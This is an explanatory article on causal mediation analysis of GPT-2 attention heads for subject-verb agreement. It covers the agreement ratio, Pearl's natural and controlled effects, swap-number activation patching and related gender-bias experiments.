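# Swap-number and zero interventions on attention heads in causal mediation analysis

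## Subject-verb agreement, attention heads and the agreement ratio

Causal mediation analysis measures how much of a cause's effect on an outcome passes through an intermediate variable, the mediator. Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues (2021) used it in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models* to find out which attention heads (the units that carry information from one word to another) help GPT-2, a 2019 language model, pick the right verb form. They ran two tests on the same heads and the same kinds of sentence. In the first, they gave a head the value it would have had if the subject had changed between singular and plural, and in the second, they set the head to zero. The two tests pointed to different heads.

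### The agreement task

English verbs in the present tense agree with their subject in number, as in "the key is" and "the keys are". Apart from "to be", they mark this agreement only in the third-person singular ("she opens", but "I open" and "they open"). For this reason, *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues, 2026) treats English as an intermediate case among the 29 languages whose attention heads it compares.

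A verb must agree with its subject even when another noun is closer to it. "The key to the cabinets" takes "is", but people sometimes make the verb agree with "cabinets" and say "are". Arehalli and Linzen (2024), in *Neural Networks as Cognitive Models of the Processing of Syntactic Constraints*, trace this finding to a 1991 study by Bock and Miller, who gave people the beginnings of sentences to complete. People made more agreement errors after "The key to the cabinets" than after "The key to the cabinet". Psycholinguists call this effect agreement attraction and the noun that causes it an attractor.

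Language models show the same effect. *Diverging Transformer Predictions for Human Sentence Processing* (von der Malsburg and Padó, 2026) tested eleven models, including GPT-2, on sentences such as "The slogan on the posters unsurprisingly was designed". It measured surprisal, the negative base-2 logarithm of a word's probability, at the verb. Surprisal averaged 5.5 bits for the right form and 11.3 for the wrong one, so the right form was typically about 56 times as probable. When the subject was singular, making the other noun plural cut the surprisal of the wrong verb by 2.4 bits, making that verb roughly five times as probable. The models still mostly got the verb right, but by a smaller margin.

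Michaelov and Arnett (2025), in *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics*, tracked how small models learn agreement during training. At first the models favoured whichever verb form was more frequent. Then they began to match the verb to the noun just before it, so accuracy rose on simple sentences but fell on some with a mismatched attractor. Later, they improved on both kinds. A test with only simple sentences therefore could not distinguish a model that tracks the subject from one that copies the number of the last noun.

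Finlayson and colleagues used six sentence structures that differ in the words around the subject and verb. Each prompt below stops just before the verb and is followed by the two verb forms the model chooses between.

| Structure | Prompt | Right / wrong verb |
|---|---|---|
| Simple agreement | The athlete | confuses / confuse |
| Within an object relative clause | The friend (that) the lawyers | like / likes |
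| Across one distractor | The kids gently | admire / admires |
| Across two distractors | The father openly and deliberately | avoids / avoid |
| Across a prepositional phrase | The mother behind the cars | approves / approve |
| Across an object relative clause | The farmer (that) the parents love | confuses / confuse |

A distractor here is an adverb that separates the subject from the verb and has no grammatical number. An attractor is a noun other than the subject. Finlayson and colleagues use the term whether or not the noun's number differs from the subject's, while Arehalli and Linzen use it only when the number differs. In the second structure, the attractor, "friend", comes before the subject, "lawyers", so the subject is still next to its verb.

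For each structure, they drew 300 prompts randomly from the possible noun-verb combinations. They generated the sentences from templates instead of taking them from real text because a noun and verb may appear together often enough in the training data for a model to produce the right verb form without relying on grammar.

### What an attention head computes

GPT-2 is a transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. It splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. In GPT-2 Small, the version whose heads Finlayson and colleagues studied, each vector has 768 numbers. The vector at first represents only the token, and each layer adds to it. Researchers call this running representation the residual stream. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final token into a probability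 for every possible next token.

The model therefore predicts the verb for "The key to the cabinets" at "cabinets", but it needs the number of "key". *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) divides the minimum a model must do into steps: recognise and store the subject's number, move it to the position of the prediction, and favour the matching verb form. Attention heads are the obvious candidates for moving the number, because only they move information between positions in a transformer.

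Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, set out what a head does in three steps. First it multiplies the running representation of each token j by a learned matrix, which gives a value vector vⱼ. This is the content available to be moved. Then it adds up the value vectors, each multiplied by an attention weight aⱼ:

r = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ

Finally, the head multiplies r by a second learned matrix, W_O, which projects r back to full length. The product W_O r is the head output, the vector that the head adds to the running representation of the current token.

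The attention weights come from a separate calculation, which *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes. The head derives a "query" vector from the current token and a "key" vector from each token up to and including the current one (the term is unrelated to the word "key" in the example sentence). It takes the dot product of the query with each key, divides by the square root of the vectors' number of dimensions, and puts the resulting scores through a softmax, a function that turns any list of numbers into positive ones that sum to 1. Suppose that at "cabinets" a head gives a weight of 0.7 to "key" and spreads the other 0.3 over the rest of the prompt. Most of what it writes is then a transformed copy of its value vector for "key". This brings the subject's number to the position where the model needs it for the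 verb if the value vector carries that number, but it doesn't help with the verb if the vector carries something else, such as the topic of the sentence.

So attention weights alone are poor evidence of what a head contributes. They give the proportions of the mixture and leave out its contents.

The heads in a layer run in parallel, and the layer adds all their outputs to the running representation. A feed-forward block, which transforms each token's vector separately, then adds its own output. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, likewise describes the running representation at any layer as the input embeddings plus everything that the heads and feed-forward blocks have added up to that point. The survey leaves out layer normalisation, a rescaling step that complicates the sum without changing the picture much. Because the representation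 is a sum, a researcher can remove one head's term, or replace it with another vector, and let the rest of the model run. Later layers take the altered sum as input, so the effects may not stay small or simple.

GPT-2 Small has 12 layers with 12 heads each, for a total of 144 heads. Layers and heads are both numbered from 0, so head 0-10 is the eleventh head of the bottom layer and head 11-11 is the last head of the top layer.

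### The agreement ratio

To measure how well the model does on a prompt, Finlayson and colleagues divide the probability of the wrong verb form by the probability of the right one. For a singular subject:

y = p(plural verb | prompt) / p(singular verb | prompt)

For a plural subject, the two forms swap places. A ratio below 1 means the model prefers the right form, and the closer the ratio is to 0, the stronger the preference. Putting the wrong form in the numerator is convenient because damage to agreement then increases y. *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* (2022) keeps the same convention.

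The ratio y compares two words and ignores the rest of the vocabulary. After "The athlete", a model may give most of its probability to words that are not verbs, and this does not affect y. The ratio is harder to compute when a verb form takes more than one token. In the models that Michaelov and Arnett tested, "admire" is one token and "admires" is two, so they multiply the probabilities of a word's tokens. Yao and colleagues avoid this by using only verbs and nouns that are single tokens in both singular and plural.

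### The total effect

A single value of y mixes two things, the model's response to the subject and any general liking it has for one verb form. To separate them, Finlayson and colleagues change the subject and see how far the ratio moves. The swap-number intervention replaces the subject with the same noun in the other number ("author" becomes "authors") and leaves everything else in the prompt alone. The null intervention leaves the whole prompt as it is. The total effect is the relative change in y between the two:

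TE = (y_swap − y_null) / y_null = y_swap / y_null − 1

The formula comes from work on gender bias. In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) gave GPT-2 the prompt "The nurse said that" and divided the probability of "he" by that of "she", getting about 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" gave probabilities of 31.5% for "he" and 2.4% for "she", a ratio of about 13.1. The total effect was 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 92.6.

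With agreement there is a catch in the bookkeeping. "Right" and "wrong" keep the meaning they had for the original prompt, even after the subject has changed. Take a singular prompt. Before the swap, y_null is the probability of the plural verb over that of the singular verb. After the swap the subject is plural, but the plural verb still sits on top of the fraction, where it is now the grammatical choice. So y_swap should be large. It is in fact the reciprocal of the ratio one would have got by starting from the plural prompt:

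y_swap(singular prompt) = 1 / y(plural prompt)

Putting this into the definition gives the identity that Finlayson and colleagues derive:

TE = 1 / (y(singular prompt) × y(plural prompt)) − 1

Suppose y is 0.02 for the singular prompt and 0.01 for the plural one, so that the wrong verb is a fiftieth as probable as the right one in the first case and a hundredth as probable in the second. Swapping the subject of the singular prompt raises the ratio from 0.02 to 1/0.01 = 100, a 5,000-fold increase, so the total effect is 4,999. Starting from the plural prompt, the ratio rises from 0.01 to 1/0.02 = 50, which is also a 5,000-fold increase. The total effect is the same from either prompt because it depends only on the product of the two values of y.

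The product also removes a constant bias. A model that ignored the subject and always gave the plural verb three times the probability of the singular would have y = 3 on the singular prompt and y = 1/3 on the plural one. The product is then 1, so the total effect is 0. Real models have biases of this sort. Finlayson and colleagues found that GPT-2 Medium's margin in favour of the right verb was wider for plural subjects than for singular ones in every structure. They suggest that the model may treat the plural form as a default. Michaelov and Arnett's word counts are consistent with this. For verbs other than "to be", the plural is the bare form, and it is more frequent than the singular in the training text of the models they studied.

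A large total effect, however, does not guarantee correct agreement on both prompts. For example, if y = 2 for the singular prompt, so that the model prefers the wrong verb by two to one, and y = 0.01 for the plural, the total effect is still 49. Yao and colleagues report accuracy separately, for this or a similar reason, and count a pair of sentences as correct only if the model gets both right. Their larger model, Pythia-1B, got both right in 94.8% of pairs at the end of training.

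In the two structures where subject and verb are adjacent, Finlayson and colleagues found average total effects between roughly 1,000 and 5,000, depending on the size of the model, though bigger models did not have consistently larger effects. The effects in the gender-bias work were below 250. Versions of GPT-2 with random weights had effects close to zero in every structure, so the preference comes from training and not from the architecture.

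Adverbs raised the total effect further, even though they put more distance between subject and verb. Finlayson and colleagues favour the explanation that an adverb signals an upcoming verb. In their data, adverbs made both verb forms more probable, and the correct form more so. Intervening nouns, or attractors, lowered the effect. Across prepositional phrases, it mattered little whether the attractor was singular or plural. The identity may explain why, since the swap changes the subject but not the attractor, so the two differ in number in one of the two prompts. Across relative clauses, the effect was larger when the attractor was singular.

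These figures are arithmetic means of a quantity with a very long upper tail, so a few prompts can dominate them. If the ratio rises 100-fold on one prompt and 10,000-fold on another, the average total effect is 5,049, which describes neither prompt. Yao and colleagues avoid this by averaging logarithms. Their "agreement gap" is the mean log of the ratio between the right verb form's probability and the wrong one's, and for Pythia-1B it was 3.48 on sentences like "The key to the cabinet". If the logarithm is natural, the right verb was typically about 32 times as probable as the wrong one, and swapping the subject multiplied the ratio by around 1,050. The model and the kind of average are different, but this suggests that thousandfold changes are not peculiar to GPT-2.

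The total effect describes the whole model, since every head and feed-forward block can change in response to the new subject. Finlayson and colleagues used the direct and indirect effects that Judea Pearl defined in 2001 to attribute part of the total effect to a single head.

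## Controlled and natural effects in Pearl's framework

Social scientists used structural equation modelling to split a total effect into parts in linear models. This method gives each arrow in a causal diagram a coefficient and multiplies the coefficients along a path. They had no comparable method for nonlinear models, and in a book published in 2000 the computer scientist Judea Pearl treated "indirect effect" as a term without operational meaning. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2001) gave the term an operational meaning.

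### The aspirin example

A drug treats a disease but gives some patients a headache. Those patients take aspirin, which may act on the disease itself or may strengthen or weaken the drug's effect. The drug is the cause, recovery is the outcome and aspirin is the mediator. The total effect compares recovery with and without the drug while patients take aspirin as they please. A health authority wants this effect if it has to decide about the drug and can't change anyone's aspirin habits. To decide whether patients on the drug should take aspirin, it needs the direct effect, which is the drug's effect while aspirin intake stays the same.

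Pearl distinguishes two ways to hold a mediator fixed when measuring a treatment's direct effect. In his example, the treatment is a drug and the mediator is aspirin intake. For the controlled effect, which he calls "prescriptive," the researcher picks a dose of aspirin and compares drug with no drug at that dose. For the natural effect, which he calls "descriptive," each patient's aspirin intake stays at whatever that patient takes without the drug.

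The two come apart for a patient who takes aspirin if and only if treated, and for whom the drug works only with aspirin. Suppose also that aspirin alone does nothing for the disease:

| | No aspirin | Aspirin |
|---|---|---|
| No drug | stays ill | stays ill |
| Drug | stays ill | recovers |

Without the drug, this patient takes no aspirin. If we hold aspirin at that level and give the drug, nothing changes, so the natural direct effect is zero. If we instead fix aspirin at one tablet, the drug determines whether the patient recovers, so the controlled direct effect at that dose is not zero. We need to know how much aspirin the patient takes when untreated to work out the natural effect, but not the controlled effect.

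It may seem odd to care about the natural version, since nobody is proposing to freeze people's aspirin habits. Pearl's answer is to imagine that the manufacturer finds a way to remove the headache. Some people will still take aspirin, in varying amounts and for other reasons, and the manufacturer wants to know whether the drug will still work for them. A controlled effect can't settle this because it assumes one dose for everybody. The average natural direct effect does settle it. (For the patient in the table, the headache-free drug would be useless.)

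### The definitions

Write x* for the reference value of the cause (no drug), x for its changed value (drug) and z for a value of the mediator. Y(x, z) is the outcome when a researcher sets the cause to x and the mediator to z. Z(x) is the value the mediator takes by itself when the cause is x, and Y(x) is the outcome when the mediator responds freely, so Y(x) = Y(x, Z(x)). For a single patient, the controlled direct effect is:

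CDE_z = Y(x, z) − Y(x*, z)

In words, this is the outcome with the drug minus the outcome without it, with the same dose z of aspirin in both cases. The natural direct effect is:

NDE = Y(x, Z(x*)) − Y(x*)

Here the patient gets the drug but takes only as much aspirin as they would have taken without it, and we subtract the outcome of leaving the patient untreated. The natural indirect effect is:

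NIE = Y(x*, Z(x)) − Y(x*)

This time the patient doesn't get the drug, but gets as much aspirin as they would have taken with it. Any change in the outcome must come from the extra aspirin.

Pearl averages each difference over patients to get population figures. Each dose of aspirin has its own controlled direct effect, but there is only one natural direct effect. Pearl shows that, in simple models with no confounding, the average natural direct effect is a weighted average of the controlled ones, where each weight is the share of untreated patients who take that dose. If 80% of untreated patients take no aspirin and 20% take one tablet, and the drug raises the recovery rate by 10 percentage points without aspirin and by 40 with one tablet, the natural direct effect is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 40 = 16 points.

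In the agreement task, the cause is the subject's number, the mediator is one attention head, and the outcome is the agreement ratio y. The null intervention corresponds to x* and the swap-number intervention to x. Finlayson and colleagues define their natural indirect effect as Pearl does, by leaving the prompt unchanged and giving one component the value it would have had after the swap. They then divide the resulting change in y by y under the null intervention. Pearl allows this kind of scaling, at least for direct effects, and mentions the proportional difference as an alternative to the plain difference.

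### Why there is no controlled indirect effect

Pearl defines a controlled and a natural version of the direct effect, but only a natural version of the indirect effect. He writes that the prescriptive formulation "has no parallel in indirect effects".

A controlled direct effect is the effect of a treatment when a mediator is held fixed. In the aspirin example, the drug affects recovery indirectly by causing headaches that lead patients to take aspirin, which also affects recovery. Fixing the aspirin dose blocks this path and leaves only the drug's direct effect on the disease. A researcher can't isolate the indirect effect in the same way, because the direct path in the diagram is a single arrow from drug to recovery, with no variable on it to hold fixed. Fixing the drug itself doesn't help, because the patient's aspirin intake then doesn't change either, which removes the effect along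 both paths.

One might try subtraction, and define a controlled indirect effect as the total effect minus the controlled direct effect. In a linear model this gives a sensible number, the same as the natural indirect effect. In general it doesn't. Take a patient who never touches aspirin, treated or not, and for whom the drug works only with aspirin. The total effect is zero. The controlled direct effect at one tablet is 1, counting recovery as 1 and illness as 0. Subtraction gives an "indirect effect" of −1 through a mediator that never moved. (The gap matters for language models too, because it is tempting to call the effect of setting a head to zero a controlled indirect effect.)

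The natural indirect effect avoids the problem by using two values of the cause. The patient's aspirin intake is what it would be with the drug, and everything else is as it would be without the drug. Pearl describes this as switching paths off rather than fixing variables, and argues that real policies sometimes do the same. In hiring, an applicant's sex can affect the decision directly, through prejudice, or indirectly, through differences in qualifications. If the law forbids employers to ask about sex, and they cannot otherwise tell, the direct path is switched off, although nobody has fixed anyone's sex or qualifications. Any remaining difference in hiring between the sexes is an indirect effect.

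With men as the reference group, the natural direct effect is the change in men's hiring if employers treated their applications as women's. The natural indirect effect is the change in men's hiring if men had women's qualifications.

### Why the effects need not add up

Natural direct and indirect effects don't always sum to the total effect. For the patient who takes aspirin only when treated, the total effect is 1, since the patient stays ill without the drug and recovers with it. The natural direct effect is 0 because the drug does nothing without aspirin, and the natural indirect effect is 0 because aspirin does nothing without the drug. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* repeats a similar example from Pearl and Mackenzie, in which a drug activates proteins in the body, and the drug and proteins act against the disease only when both are present.

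Pearl's Theorem 3 gives the relation that does hold in general:

TE(x* → x) = NIE(x* → x) − NDE(x → x*)

The total effect of a change from x* to x is its natural indirect effect minus the natural direct effect of the reverse change. The natural indirect effect is Y(x*, Z(x)) − Y(x*). The natural direct effect of going from x back to x* keeps the mediator at Z(x), so it equals Y(x*, Z(x)) − Y(x). Subtracting the second from the first cancels Y(x*, Z(x)) and leaves Y(x) − Y(x*), which is the total effect.

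To find the reverse direct effect for our patient, we start with them taking both the drug and aspirin, then take away only the drug. They go from recovery to illness, a change of −1. Subtracting this from the natural indirect effect of 0 gives the correct total effect, 0 − (−1) = 1. By the same theorem, the total effect also equals the natural direct effect minus the reverse natural indirect effect.

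In a linear model, the minus sign cancels and the total effect is the sum of the natural direct and indirect effects. Suppose the drug adds 2 points to a health score by itself and also makes the patient take one tablet of aspirin, which adds another 3. The natural direct effect is 2, the natural indirect effect is 3 and the total is 5. Removing the drug but keeping the aspirin lowers the score by 2, so subtracting this reverse direct effect is the same as adding the forward one: 3 − (−2) = 5. The controlled direct effect is also 2 at any fixed dose of aspirin. Richardson and Rotnitzky (2014), in *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins*, point out that this is why there was no need to separate controlled from natural effects in the older literature on linear models. The symmetry fails when the drug and the aspirin interact, meaning that the drug's effect depends on the level of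 aspirin.

Transformers are nonlinear, so direct and indirect effects need not sum to the total effect. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, a study of gender bias, found that they roughly did and called this surprising.

The choice of scale also matters. Theorem 3 is about differences, while Finlayson and colleagues use relative changes. If we divide each effect by the outcome at its own starting point, the relation turns from a subtraction into a division:

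1 + TE = (1 + NIE) / (1 + reverse NDE)

In the earlier example, swapping the subject of a singular prompt raised y from 0.02 to 100, a total effect of 4,999. Suppose that keeping the original prompt but giving one head its value from the swapped prompt raises y from 0.02 to 0.04, a natural indirect effect of 1. The head doubled the ratio, and about twelve doublings make a 5,000-fold increase, so on a logarithmic scale the head accounts for roughly a twelfth of the change. Dividing the indirect effect by the total effect would give one part in 4,999, which understates the head's share.

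### Pure, total and natural

Robins and Greenland (1992) had already split effects in this way before Pearl, in *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects*. According to Richardson and Rotnitzky, Pearl adopted Robins and Greenland's definition of the "pure direct effect" and renamed it the natural direct effect.

The older scheme has a second pair of names, "total direct" and "total indirect". Robins, Richardson and Shpitser (2020), in *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis*, set out how the four fit together. One can get from Y(x*) to Y(x) in two steps, changing either the direct path or the mediator first. The step taken first is a pure effect, because the other path is still at its reference value. The step taken second is a total effect, and it includes whatever the two paths do only in combination. A pure effect and a total effect therefore always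 sum to the overall effect, while two pure effects may not. ("Total indirect effect" is an unlucky name, since it is not the total effect of anything. Nguyen, Schmid and Stuart (2019), in *Clarifying causal mediation analysis for the applied researcher*, avoid it for that reason.)

Pearl's natural indirect effect is the pure indirect effect. Many later authors, however, use "natural indirect effect" for the total indirect effect, in which the cause is at its changed value x and only the mediator moves. The manual for Stata's *mediate* command does this under the heading "Pearl's labeling of effects". Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) do the same for language models in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*. They cite Pearl for the definition, but explain in a footnote that Pearl holds the cause at the other value and that they call his quantity the pure indirect effect.

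| Formula | Robins and Greenland | Pearl | Stata | Vaidyanathan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y(x, Z(x*)) − Y(x*) | pure direct | natural direct | natural direct | pure direct |
| Y(x*, Z(x)) − Y(x*) | pure indirect | natural indirect | pure natural indirect | pure indirect |
| Y(x) − Y(x, Z(x*)) | total indirect | reverse natural indirect, sign flipped | natural indirect | natural indirect |
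| Y(x) − Y(x*, Z(x)) | total direct | reverse natural direct, sign flipped | total natural direct | no separate name |

The two definitions of the indirect effect can give different values. In an example from Nguyen and colleagues, a student called Bo has a college-readiness score of 4 without a preparation course and 9 with it. The course raises Bo's self-awareness from low to high. If Bo took the course but self-awareness stayed low, the score would be 7. So 3 of the 5 points are a direct effect, and the other 2 are an indirect effect as Stata defines it. Pearl's indirect effect depends on Bo's score without the course but with high self-awareness, which is missing here. If that score were 5, Pearl's indirect effect would be 1, and if it were 4, the effect would be 0.

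Nguyen and colleagues recommend the version with the cause at x when a researcher assumes a direct effect and wants to know whether there is also a mediated effect. They suspect this is the usual situation, which may explain why methods papers favour that version.

With language models, it also isn't obvious which prompt should count as the reference. Finlayson and colleagues treat the original prompt as the reference and the swapped prompt as the change. Vaidyanathan and colleagues write about activation patching, which replaces an internal value in one run of a model with the value from another run. They treat the "clean" prompt as the treatment and the "corrupted" prompt as the baseline. Suppose a researcher runs the model on the original prompt but gives a head its value from the swapped prompt. Under Finlayson and colleagues' convention, this measures Pearl's natural indirect effect,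 also called the pure indirect effect. Under Vaidyanathan and colleagues' convention, if the original prompt is clean and the swapped one corrupted, the same run measures the total indirect effect with the sign reversed. Readers comparing two papers should therefore check which prompt the model ran on and where the inserted value came from, rather than rely on the names of the effects.

### Estimating natural effects in people and in networks

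Controlled direct effects are fairly easy to estimate in people, at least in principle. A researcher can randomise both the drug and the aspirin, giving or withholding each, and compare the four resulting groups.

Natural effects are much harder to measure. To find Y(x, Z(x*)) for a patient, we need to know how much aspirin the patient takes without the drug, and then see how the patient does with the drug and that much aspirin. This is a nested counterfactual, and it requires observing the same patient twice. Robins and colleagues note that this is usually impossible because the patient is no longer in the same condition after the first experiment. Robins and Greenland showed that even a trial that gives each person the drug in one period and no drug in another cannot separate direct from indirect effects without special assumptions if it randomises only the exposure.

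Pearl avoids this problem by assuming that, among patients with the same background characteristics, how much aspirin someone would take without the drug is independent of how they would respond to the drug at any given dose of aspirin. A researcher can then combine two ordinary experiments without having to put any patient in two conditions. One experiment randomises both the drug and aspirin, and the other randomises only the drug and records how much aspirin people take.

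Nobody can test this assumption, because it concerns a patient's aspirin intake in one world and the same patient's recovery in another, and, as Richardson and Rotnitzky observe, no randomised experiment could show both. Robins and colleagues give a hypothetical case where it fails. In a trial of ivermectin for river blindness, participants have access to a clinic that treats a dangerous side effect of the drug. Outside the trial, people buy ivermectin from local shops and have no clinic. The clinic's effect on people's sight if they took ivermectin as they do outside the trial is a natural direct effect, with ivermectin as the mediator. But people who readily accept medical care are more likely to buy ivermectin outside the trial, and also more likely to use the clinic when there is one. So their drug-taking in one world is linked to their outcome in the other, and Pearl's formula can give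 the wrong answer. Even a trial that randomised both ivermectin and access to the clinic would not reveal the problem.

Robins and colleagues prefer to split the cause into parts. If nicotine affects the risk of a heart attack only by raising blood pressure, and the rest of a cigarette doesn't affect blood pressure, then the natural direct effect of smoking, with blood pressure as the mediator, is the effect of smoking nicotine-free cigarettes. A trial could measure this effect, but only if someone can make such a cigarette and the biological assumptions hold.

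Most of these difficulties disappear with a neural network. The gender-bias study *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* compares a prompt to a patient. We can't know how a patient given drug A would have done on drug B, but we can run a model on the same prompt under any intervention, and earlier runs don't affect later ones. To compute a head's natural indirect effect, a researcher runs the swapped prompt and records the head's value, runs the original prompt and records the agreement ratio, then runs the original prompt again with the recorded value in place of the head's own. The nested counterfactual Y(x*, Z(x)) is the ratio from the last run. The researcher doesn't have to assume anything about how the two worlds are linked, having observed both. Average effects still depend on which prompts the researcher chooses, but the effect for each prompt is exact.

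Networks also have the advantage that a researcher can set the mediator to a value, which both controlled and natural effects require. With people, it often isn't clear what that would involve. For example, it is hard to say how one would hold Bo's self-awareness at "low" while changing nothing else. A head's value is a set of numbers in a computer's memory, which a researcher can overwrite. The researcher must still decide which numbers to overwrite, since "the value of the head" could mean either the attention weights or the head output.

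## The swap-number intervention on an attention head

A head's natural indirect effect measures how much of the effect of changing the subject's number passes through that head. If inserting the head's value from the swapped prompt shifts the model towards the other verb form, some information about number passes through the head.

### The procedure

One of the prompts that Finlayson and colleagues used is "The mother behind the cars", where "approves" is right and "approve" is wrong. The procedure takes three runs of the model:

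1. Run it on the swapped prompt, "The mothers behind the cars", and store the head's value.
2. Run it on the original prompt and record the agreement ratio y, which here is p(approve) / p(approves).
3. Run it on the original prompt again, overwrite the head's value with the stored one, and record y again.

Suppose y is 0.020 without the stored value and 0.025 with it. The ratio has risen by a quarter, so the head's indirect effect on this prompt is 0.25. Finlayson and colleagues average this relative change over prompts and verbs:

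NIE(z) = E_{u,v} [ y_{null, z_swap-number}(u, v) / y_null(u, v) − 1 ]

Here u is the prompt, v is the verb, z is the head and E is the average. Each term has a counterpart in Pearl's notation:

| Finlayson and colleagues | Pearl | In the model |
|---|---|---|
| y_null | Y(x*) | y on the original prompt |
| z_swap-number | Z(x) | the head's value on the swapped prompt |
| y_{null, z_swap-number} | Y(x*, Z(x)) | y on the original prompt with the stored value inserted |

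The intervention takes little compute. One run on the swapped prompt can supply the stored values of all 144 heads in GPT-2 Small, so each prompt needs 146 runs. The 300 prompts for one sentence structure need 43,800 runs.

Only the layers after an overwritten head respond to the change. A head's score therefore includes the effect of what later layers do with its output, and the scores of two heads can count the same information. Suppose one head copies the subject's number from "mother" to "behind", a later head copies it from "behind" to "cars", and the number has no other route to the verb. Swapping either head's output would then produce the whole effect, so the scores of different heads can't be treated as shares of a single total.

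Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe the same three runs for activation patching in general. They run a model on "The Colosseum is in" with one component's value taken from "The Eiffel Tower is in", and check whether "Paris" becomes more probable. They call this kind of prompt change symmetric token replacement, and require the replacement to have as many tokens as the original. A noun's singular and plural forms should also have the same token count when its number is swapped, because otherwise every later word would shift position and the stored values would no longer line up with the words.

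One can also run the model on the swapped prompt and insert the head's value from the original one. For subject-verb agreement, the choice of direction hardly affects the ranking of heads. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked heads both ways and found a rank correlation of 0.996, where 1 would mean identical rankings. They attribute this to the similarity of the two prompts, which differ in only one word.

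### Zero, positive and negative scores

If a head has the same value on both prompts, inserting the stored value changes nothing and the score is exactly zero, however much the model depends on the head. Suppose a head signals that a present-tense verb is due, in the same way after "mother" and "mothers". Without the head, the model might be unable to choose a verb form properly, but the head would still score zero. The equivalent in Pearl's example is a patient who takes one aspirin a day with or without the drug. Even if the aspirin is keeping this patient alive, the drug has no indirect effect on them through aspirin.

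Some of what a head does scores zero simply because it is the same on both prompts. GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so the representation of a word cannot depend on later words. In "The friend that the lawyers", the subject is "lawyers", so a head's output at "friend" is the same whether the subject is singular or plural. A constant preference for plural verbs also scores zero.

A positive score means that y rises, so the model moves towards the verb form that is wrong for the original subject and right for the swapped one. We would expect this from a head that passes on the subject's number. The score should be positive whether the original subject is singular or plural, because y always defines "right" and "wrong" by the original prompt.

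A negative score means that y falls, so the head's value from the plural prompt makes the model favour the singular verb more strongly. This could happen if the head counteracts other heads that pass on the grammatical number.

Zhang and Nanda tested for heads of this kind on another task, in which GPT-2 Small completes a sentence such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary". Earlier work had identified two heads that make the right name less likely. Zhang and Nanda detected only one of them when they measured the effect of patching by the change in the right answer's probability, but they detected both when they used the logit difference. They recommend the logit difference partly because it can detect negative components.

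A logit is the score a model gives each word before the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The logit difference between two words is the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, so the logarithm of y is a logit difference as well:

ln y = logit(wrong verb) − logit(right verb)

On any one prompt, then, y and the logit difference agree about whether a head is positive or negative, but their averages over prompts can disagree. Because y is never negative, its relative change can't go below −1, but it has no upper limit. If intervening on a head doubles y on half the prompts and halves it on the rest, the head's scores are 1 and −0.5, which average 0.25, while the average change in log y is zero. A small positive average score may therefore come from a head that has no consistent direction.

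### The gender-bias experiments

Finlayson and colleagues took this procedure and the formula for the total effect from *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, a study of gender bias. That study was an early example of a wider shift from visualising attention to intervening on it, which Kadem and Zheng (2026) trace in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*.

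The prompt "The nurse said that" comes from the experiments on neurons, which are single entries in the model's vectors. For attention heads, Vig and colleagues used sentences from Winobias and Winogender, two datasets that test for gender bias in how a model interprets pronouns. One prompt is "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". The continuation "was caring" implies that "she" is the nurse, while "was screaming" implies that "she" is the farmer. The measure y is the probability of "was screaming" divided by that of "was caring", so a low y means the model follows the stereotype of nurses as women. The swap-gender intervention changes "she" to "he".

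They swapped one head at a time, then all the heads in a layer, and then other groups. In GPT-2 Small, a few heads in the middle layers had much larger indirect effects than the rest. A model with random weights did not show this pattern. In one example, of the three heads with the largest effects, head 5-10 attended to the stereotypical candidate, head 5-8 to the words after it, and head 4-6 to the other candidate.

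To see how few heads could account for the effect, Vig and colleagues used a greedy algorithm, which at each step adds the head that increases the joint effect most. Ten heads were enough to match the effect of swapping all 144, and the first six came from layers 4 and 5. Many of the other 134 heads reduce the effect, so a greedy algorithm selects them last, and their absence from the first ten doesn't mean they do nothing.

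The main results come from a filtered dataset, from which Vig and colleagues removed examples with a negative total effect and the lowest quarter of those with a positive one. For GPT-2 Small, this left 87 of the 160 Winobias examples and raised the average total effect from 0.115 to 0.249. The filter makes the bias look larger than it is on the full dataset, but they found the same concentration in a few heads in every version of the data they examined.

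They also compared the effect of swapping all heads together with the sum of the effects of swapping each one alone. The two differed by at most 11.3%, so they concluded that the heads work mostly independently. They then measured each head's effect with "she" in the prompt and with "he". A line fitted to the pairs of values had a slope of 1.04 and explained 78% of the variance, so a head's effect was about the same in both settings on average. Vaidyanathan and colleagues attribute this, like their own result for agreement, to the similarity of two prompts that differ by one pronoun.

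### Shares of the effect on the ratio scale

The total effects in these experiments were much smaller than those for agreement. When the total effect is large, a head's score is far below its share of that effect, as in the earlier example of a head that doubled y.

Suppose a head accounts for a tenth of a 5,000-fold change in y, measured on a logarithmic scale. The natural logarithm of 5,000 is about 8.52, so inserting the head's value from the swapped prompt raises ln y by 0.852. This multiplies y by 2.34, so the head's score is 1.34, compared with a total effect of 4,999. The table gives the scores for other shares of the same total.

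| Share of the change in ln y | Indirect effect |
|---|---|
| −50% | −0.99 |
| −10% | −0.57 |
| 10% | 1.34 |
| 25% | 7.41 |
| 50% | 69.7 |
| 100% | 4,999 |

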